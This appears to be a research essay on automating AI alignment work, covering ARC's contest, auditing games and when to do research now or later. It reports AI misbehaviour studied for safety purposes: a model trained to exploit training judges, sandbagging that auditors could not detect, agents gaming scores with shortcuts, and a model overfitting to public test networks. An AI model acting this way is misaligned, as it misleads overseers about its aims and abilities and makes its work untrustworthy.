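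There was a good reason to change the test, although changing it after the favoured approach had lost makes a later win less convincing. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio was 1/64 in their four-layer networks, 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. For the version that tracks corrections up to third order, the conjectured limit on the error is 512 times as high at 1/8 as at 1/64. The second phase was also closer to real models in this respect, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a ratio of 1/128.

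The first phase still showed how quickly the method gets worse as networks get deeper. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the methods that contestants published, reports that one contestant found the gain from third-order corrections fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. An update to the survey describes a new mechanistic method that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but running the network on carefully chosen inputs still gave an error about eight times lower.

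All of this concerns random networks, and ARC needs methods for trained ones. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that whatever a network does has a good explanation, but that finding one is probably much harder than training the network. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. It could find out this quickly because the restatement gave it a standard for deciding whether its methods are good enough, which it previously lacked.

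### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers can also plant a known answer. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated judges used in training, even by exploiting the judges' errors. Three of four teams identified this goal. The fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't examine its weights or training data, did not.

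The game made a vague question, whether an audit would reveal a model's real aims, measurable. AI agents can play it too. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. It has since released an open-source replication of the flawed model so that others can practise on it.

A good game also includes models without a flaw, since otherwise an auditor who always reported one would look successful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors couldn't reliably tell models that did badly on purpose from models that were simply weak.

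The main weakness of auditing games is that organisers can plant only flaws they have thought of, usually by briefly retraining an ordinary model. A flaw that developed during normal training might be harder to find. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports on a study by Fornasiere and colleagues of activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles did much worse without a safe base model. The organisers of a game normally have one, because they planted the flaw themselves. A company worried about its newest model may have no version that it knows to be safe. Fornasiere and colleagues tested a worst case, though, and an oracle trained on an early version of a model might still work on a later one.

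### Better scores without more safety

The score on any of these restatements can improve while the original concern remains. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues' agents used the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often correct. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Both tricks raised the score, but neither showed how a weak supervisor can teach a strong student.

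Harder test problems from a different source didn't expose these shortcuts, because the most common answer can be a good guess on those problems too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents work on several domains at once and that people test the results on entirely new datasets. If a shortcut has a 30% chance of working in each new domain, independently of the other domains, it has less than a 3% chance of working in three. Shortcuts that depend on something common to all the domains will survive more often.

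A method also must not be fitted to the test used to check it, which can happen even when the answers are hidden. An agent can change one prediction, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether its score rises. In ARC's contest, one entrant who left almost all the work to language models noticed a sudden improvement and found that a model had fitted its method to the public test networks. After the first phase, the organisers rescored the entries and removed the top two. jamesrahenry reports that no published technique could explain their scores.

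Experts can look for another kind of problem by trying to find something that satisfies the definition but clearly doesn't address the concern, as Sutter and colleagues did with random networks. An organisation could pay outsiders for such examples, or have agents search for them, before it spends money on improving the score.

ARC added a safeguard that relies on human judgement. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves ARC's understanding. The judges are less interested in methods that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody can decipher. Contestants who are unsure why their code works are supposed to say so, and to label a language model's explanation as guesswork if they haven't validated it. ARC will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring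 entries, so the score helps people choose the few methods that might teach them something.

### Whether people have to restate a problem only once

One objection is that restating a problem is the hard conceptual work, so an agent that then raises a score has automated only the easy part. People chose all the restatements described here. For example, deciding that an explanation should predict the effects of swapping neurons' activity took a kind of judgement that AI has not yet shown much of.

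The usual reply is that people have to restate a problem only once, while agents can work on the result for as long as they have computing power. If a problem takes 500 hours to restate and 5,000 hours to solve, and AI makes the solving 50 times as fast, the total falls from 5,500 hours to 600. The project then goes about nine times as fast, even though AI did none of the conceptual work. If the restatement has to be redone three times, at 500 hours each time, the total falls from 7,000 hours to 2,100, and the project goes only about 3.3 times as fast.

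A conceptual problem usually has to be restated more than once before it can be checked reliably. ARC had to rewrite its principle and then change the networks in its contest, and Wen and colleagues kept patching their test as agents found new tricks. Chen and colleagues say that benchmarks need newly curated tasks for each more capable model because the old ones become too easy.

However, each revision can teach researchers something about the original problem. An overview by one of ARC's researchers describes how progress on concrete problems gave the team more philosophical clarity, which in turn led to more technical progress. If this is typical, faster work on the technical problems will also speed up some of the conceptual work. ARC is hiring an engineer to lead the automation of its research, so it may soon be a good test case. Christiano still expects that conceptual research by AI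 may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term.

### Problems that have resisted restatement

According to the same ARC overview, one problem the team has not managed to restate is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means determining whether a particular output looks good for the right reasons. The bank's camera is an example, since its footage can look normal either because nothing has happened or because a burglar has tampered with it. The idea seems sensible in English, but the overview reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and its writer can't explain how it would work.

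ARC also needs a way to describe the structure that training adds to a network. Its researchers have some ideas based on compression, but they don't yet have even one non-trivial example that they fully understand. According to the overview, continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

Another unsolved problem is what to align an AI system to. ARC's plan eventually needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. The function would have to distinguish making the world better from making the user believe it is better. ARC has spent little time on this question recently, and the overview describes it as the most neglected part of the agenda.

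For these problems, researchers have few or no cases with known answers on which to test a restatement. They can simulate a tampered camera, but they can't look up the correct score for a future society. Bowkis and colleagues identify a more ordinary example, steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions. A score for that would have to measure how much safer AI became because a team pursued one direction instead of another, and researchers can't rerun the field to compare the results.

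## What to do now and what to leave until later

Researchers have to choose what to work on now without knowing which directions are worth pursuing. If AI will soon make some of that work much easier, they also have to choose what to put off.

Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, raised this problem about his own experiments in interpretability and anomaly detection. Future AI systems could probably do much of the work, and Jenner thought people might not need the results to use the first such systems safely. If both are true, researchers should do the work later, when AI can speed it up. The first condition is not enough on its own. A company has to test whether it can trust its first automated researchers before it relies on them, even if they could easily run the test themselves.

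Until then, Jenner would work on practical ways to use those first systems safely, such as testing whether a company's safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them. He would also work on problems that AI will be slow to take over, ideally ones whose solutions create more work that AI can do. For example, a good definition of an explanation lets agents search for explanations of real networks.

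Jenner gives two reasons for caution. First, it is hard to develop new concepts without running experiments, so researchers may need some experiments now even if AI could run them for less later. These would probably differ in type and number from experiments run for their own sake. Second, he doesn't much trust his forecasts of which research AI will automate early. He concludes that expected automation should shift the field's mix of work, but not drastically.

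### A rule with four inputs

A researcher can use Jenner's argument to decide whether to do a project now or later by estimating how much work it would take now, how much it would take after the speed-up, when somebody needs the result, and how likely the speed-up is to come in time.

Suppose one researcher could finish a project in 12 months, and there is a 60% chance that in 18 months AI will have improved enough to cut that to 2 months. Otherwise, it will still take 12. If the researcher waits 18 months to start, the project will take an expected 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 researcher-months of work, half as much as if they start now. But the result will arrive at month 20 or month 30 instead of month 12.

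| Deadline | If the researcher starts now | If the researcher waits 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months 12 to 19 | In time | Too late |
| Months 20 to 29 | In time | 60% chance of being in time |
| Month 30 or later | In time | In time |

If nobody needs the result before month 30, waiting takes less work on average, even if the speed-up is unlikely, because the project never comes to require more work. With a deadline at month 24, the choice depends on what the result is worth. Someone who waits and sees no speed-up can abandon the project, so waiting takes 1.2 researcher-months on average but produces the result 60% of the time. Starting now takes 10.8 more researcher-months and raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so it is the better choice if the result is worth more than 27 researcher-months.

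The researcher doesn't have to decide this today. With a deadline at month 24, they can work on something else until month 12 and still finish on time at today's speed. After that, the longer they wait, the more they rely on the speed-up to finish on time. Research projects often overrun, so a careful researcher would start somewhat before month 12.

A researcher who postpones a project presumably does other useful work in the meantime, so the rule is mostly about which work to do first. Suppose they have a 12-month experimental project, which AI will make six times as fast at month 18, and a 12-month conceptual project, which it won't speed up. If they do the experiments first, they finish both projects at month 24. If they do the conceptual work first, they are halfway through the experiments when the speed-up arrives, and they finish at month 19. If the speed-up never comes, they finish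 at month 24 in either order. Doing the conceptual work first therefore has no downside unless somebody needs the experimental result early.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues did an older version of this calculation for computers. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999) assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a computation that would take less than 26 months on a current machine should start immediately, but a longer one finishes sooner if the buyer waits for a better machine. For a computation of 41.2 months, the best wait is a year, which brings the finish forward by 3.25 months.

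That result depends on buying the computer only once. A researcher can switch to a better model halfway through a project, so waiting reduces the labour needed but can't make the project finish sooner. If research speed doubled every six months, a project with 12 months of work at today's speed would take about 7.5 months if it started now. If it started in six months, it would take only 4.6 months but finish three months later.

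Waiting also gives people time to learn which work matters. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called the lack of this knowledge nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because it might address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would do anyway. But the expert surveys he used put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has far less time to learn, so this reason for waiting is now much weaker.

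### Work that can't be hurried

In the worked example, waiting can delay the result but can't prevent it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a case where waiting could prevent it. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of continuous work. If powerful AI is 26 years away and work on the 25-year pieces starts two years late, they won't be finished in time, however many researchers join later.

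Soares thinks experiments on the behaviour of current systems are easy to divide among many people, but finding the right concepts is not. Einstein's general relativity took years of one person's thought, and some fields have had to wait for a new generation that grew up with better tools and noticed what was wrong with the old framework. Soares was arguing against speeding up AI, but his point applies equally to starting conceptual research late.

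Soares invented the 25-year figure to illustrate the point. Taken literally, it would give little reason to start now, because nobody who expects powerful AI within a few years could finish the work without AI or a very long pause. The case for starting now depends more on whether AI can shorten a single line of thought or only run many at once. In November 2026 Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, so the time people have spent on a problem is a poor guide to how long it will take with AI. But that problem had a precise statement and a checkable answer, and Soares is concerned about problems that don't yet have either. Ord accepts that some research needs an early start, but he is less certain of this than of his other points, and he says business examples suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

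In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues more broadly against leaving safety to the last moment. He accepts that some safety work has to wait until powerful AI is nearly finished, since nobody can look for bugs in code that doesn't exist. Researchers will also know more by then about how the AI works. But they will be in a hurry, because a less careful developer may be about to deploy its own system.

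Much of what alignment researchers need takes calendar time. New concepts may take years to develop and years more to win broad agreement. Complex tools need building and testing, and a field can't hire many competent people at short notice. Researchers may also catch a model deceiving them and still not know how to stop it. If the solution requires a completely different design, they won't have time to start again. Early safety results could have steered developers towards that design while they were still choosing.

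Byrnes prefers to do some safety work now and some later, and to plan for both. That is compatible with the waiting rule, but it shows how easily someone could misjudge the rule's inputs. A concept is needed by the time people must start persuading a company to act on it, which could be years before the company deploys a dangerous system. Byrnes also warned that the endgame might already have begun. He didn't believe it then, but the acceleration that METR measured in 2026 makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

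Early work may be useful even if researchers don't finish it. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a half-developed theory can guide what future AI works on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising. Williams's test with 3SUM supports this, since the public Claude models succeeded only when they had a student's notes on failed attempts. This evidence comes from mathematics, though, where everyone could tell that the models had succeeded.

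In a comment on Nesov's essay, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines still make such research about 10 times less useful. It takes time away from work on current systems or policy, and a mistaken theory could lead future AI in the wrong direction. The factor of 10 is a guess, but it is right to compare this research with the other work people could be doing.

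### Whether AI labour will go to alignment

A speed-up helps only if somebody uses it on the problem. AI companies currently assign most of their researchers to making AI more capable, and they may assign AI labour the same way. A company with a rival a few months behind will still have the same reason to put capabilities first.

In the worked example, if there is a 60% chance that the speed-up comes and a 50% chance that anyone then uses it on the project, the chance that the project benefits is only 30%. The expected time if we wait rises from 6 months to 9.

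However, alignment research might speed up even if companies don't change their priorities. If a company always devotes 5% of its labour to alignment, cheap AI labour increases its alignment research along with its other research. Alignment could gain more, because many of its experiments need less computing power. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder alignment becomes as AI systems improve, which nobody knows.

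Researchers outside the companies may also be able to do the work themselves. In the discussion of Nesov's essay, Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI agents are unlikely to pursue a direction that a company's leaders don't respect, so researchers should spend time now making their case credible. John Wentworth replied that no company has kept a large lead for long, and outsiders can use the public models. Others pointed out that companies have the chips and might stop selling access to their best systems. If progress accelerates, a 90-day delay in public access could also mean a large difference in ability.

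The 3SUM result partly supports both sides. Anthropic's internal model apparently didn't need the notes, but the public models were still good enough for a subscriber with a useful idea. So outside researchers have a reasonable fallback for theory, but Jurkovic's advice seems better for experiments that need thousands of chips.

### Skill gained by doing the work

Postponing a project also postpones what people would learn from it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, describes two models of how people and AI will work together. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain total amount of research, most of which AI will do, so anything people do now is a small part of the total. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI's work, so a person who understands a problem 10% better gets 10% more out of every agent.

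In the worked example, waiting saves six researcher-months on average. Even if nobody needs the result soon, starting now is better when the skill gained will be worth more than six researcher-months of later work. That is quite possible in the multiplicative picture, because the same skill would improve the output of many agents.

A commenter on the post doubted that understanding one problem well would remain a bottleneck for long. The commenter thought that not knowing how to use a powerful model safely would limit companies more often, and that work on oversight would help every project, not just one. The commenter therefore advised working on whatever makes automated research safe to use, on problems that AI will be slow to speed up, and on problems, such as ARC's, that a few years of effort could turn into easier ones for AI.

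Another commenter found language models useful only on subjects they almost knew already, because they could then spot a wrong answer quickly. This is one person's experience, but it matches the reports from alignment theorists. It is a reason to learn a subject well enough to judge answers, but not to spend a year writing code by hand if a year of working with agents would teach a researcher more about experiments.

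### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith's plan could also justify leaving some conceptual work until later. Its first goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build this mainly by doing more of the experimental work they already do, without major conceptual advances. He doesn't think this is circular, since people wouldn't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics.

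Automated experiments would then test ways of checking conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who can't judge string theory well could use the model to reproduce those results. They could also have models predict what will happen in a simulated society, then run the simulation to check the predictions. If a way of checking answers works in many such cases, people have some reason to trust it on arguments whose conclusions they can't compare with a known answer.

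If the plan works, conceptual research will also take much less human effort, so some of it should wait. Carlsmith doesn't recommend a particular balance, but his plan suggests dividing the work by when people will need it. Theory needed only for superintelligence could be left to the automated researchers. People have to work out the argument for trusting those researchers first, and that work is partly conceptual because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk.

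Leaving conceptual work until later is riskier than leaving experiments, because several things have to go right in turn. Suppose there is an 80% chance that experiments are automated in time, a 50% chance that the tests then produce a reliable way to check arguments, and a 70% chance that companies then use it. The chance of all three is 28%. These numbers are invented, but when the later steps are uncertain, the chance that every step succeeds is always lower than the chance that the first one does.

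The middle link is open to Bowkis and colleagues' objection about errors that nobody catches. A method that works for string theory might not work for deciding whether a model is scheming. They add that existing methods for splitting a hard question into easier ones have no good way to recombine the answers when those answers share sources of error.

*We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* objects to the timetable. It concerns problems that would remain even if AI did what people intended, such as moral error and the welfare of AI systems. It argues that AI will by default be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so progress could become uncontrollably fast before AI can help with the philosophy. It favors pausing AI development, though its author doubts that a pause is achievable.

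Carlsmith shares part of this concern. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through a lot of automated alignment research while AI was rapidly improving itself, so his plan still requires companies to slow down. The results from 2026 suggest that the plan's first step is only partly complete. Agents can improve a score on a known fault, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents couldn't reliably design an experiment to answer an open question. Testing new ways to check arguments will require many such experiments.

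### Advice for four researchers

Experimentalists have no reason to postpone tasks that have a good automatic score, because agents can do them now. Large, open-ended engineering projects should usually wait, unless people need the results to use the next generation of models safely. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, suggests that researchers in some fields spend a meaningful part of their time writing precise proposals for agents to carry out later and preparing measures that are hard to game. This approach works better for experiments that agents can run in parallel than for a long sequence in which each experiment depends on the last.

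Hobbhahn also recommends building systems that improve whenever a new model comes out. For example, a team that wants to use a model to monitor other AI systems could prepare tests of whether it hides its abilities or would collude with the systems it monitors. When a new model passed, the team could start using it as a monitor immediately.

If AI speeds up conceptual work first, the experimentalist will regret writing proposals, because models will produce good ones in minutes and the field will lack finished experiments. If neither kind of work speeds up much, people can still use the proposals, but they will get the results later than they could have.

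Theorists can already hand many proofs to AI, but it is less certain that AI will speed up conceptual work, so they should start now on questions that determine what agents will measure or build. They should also write down partial results and failed attempts in enough detail for a model to continue from them. Theory that matters only for superintelligence can wait if Carlsmith is right, though Soares would start it immediately.

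If models become good at conceptual work as early as they become good at experiments, they may redo a theorist's year of work in a week. The theorist would still be better at judging the result for having done that work, but would have done more good by helping to run experiments. If conceptual work takes even longer to speed up than expected, starting early will have been worth more.

A newcomer gains little by waiting to enter the field, because an agent can't do their learning for them. Projects of two or three months, with agents doing much of the coding, would let a newcomer change direction as the tools improve. Jurkovic expects a period when companies are eager to hire people to supervise many agents, and thinks those without recognised qualifications or good relations with the companies will be less likely to get the jobs. A newcomer should therefore publish some finished work early.

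Only part of this advice depends on the forecast. If experiments don't become much cheaper, the newcomer should spend longer on engineering, because it will stay valuable. If conceptual work speeds up first, they should choose projects that need real experiments and access to chips. Either way, a three-month project commits them to much less than a four-year doctorate.

A research lead should start immediately on anything that AI won't make faster, because it will take as much effort later as it does now. Hobbhahn lists physical security, changes to an organisation's habits, and agreements about who gets computing power, all of which can take months or years.

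Before depending on automated research, the lead should also find out how well the team can check it. Bowkis and colleagues propose a trial in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The lead could repeat the trial with different review methods and keep the method that missed the fewest serious errors. If conceptual work speeds up first, the trial should use arguments instead of experiments, and the lead will need more reviewers and fewer chips.

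### Why the field needs a mixture

The advice to the experimentalist and the theorist changes most if conceptual work speeds up first, and a field that had followed only the original advice would have put its effort in the wrong place. Suppose a group has ten researcher-years to divide between the two kinds of work. If experimental work speeds up first, conceptual work done now is worth four times as much as experimental work, and the reverse holds if conceptual work speeds up first. Suppose also that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so returns diminish.

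A group that was certain AI would automate experiments first would spend 9.4 of its ten years on conceptual work. If it thought this 60% likely, it would do best to spend 6.2 years on conceptual work and 3.8 on experiments. This is close to Jenner's conclusion that expected automation should shift the mix without transforming it. Without diminishing returns, even at 60%, the group would do best on average by spending all ten years on conceptual work. The case for a mixture therefore depends on the first few projects of each kind being more valuable than the last, which seems likely in a field with many neglected questions.

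The mixture can exist across the field rather than within each person's work. One researcher can specialise in theory while another builds pipelines, as long as researchers don't all make the same bet. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters even more for how people act together than for what each person does.

Researchers also need to consider how much good their work would do in each timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this leverage and recommends weighing it together with each timeline's probability. If a project would do three times as much good in a slow timeline as in a fast one, the slow timeline contributes more to the project's expected value even if it is half as likely. Some long projects are therefore worth starting even if AI will probably overtake them.

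The right mixture will also change. Africa recommends that funders stop paying mainly for implementing well-specified technical work and watch for new ways of checking alignment claims. A tool that quickly turned a formal definition into testable predictions could make conceptual work much easier to automate. A theorist who had just begun a two-year project would then have good reason to stop and re-estimate the four inputs.
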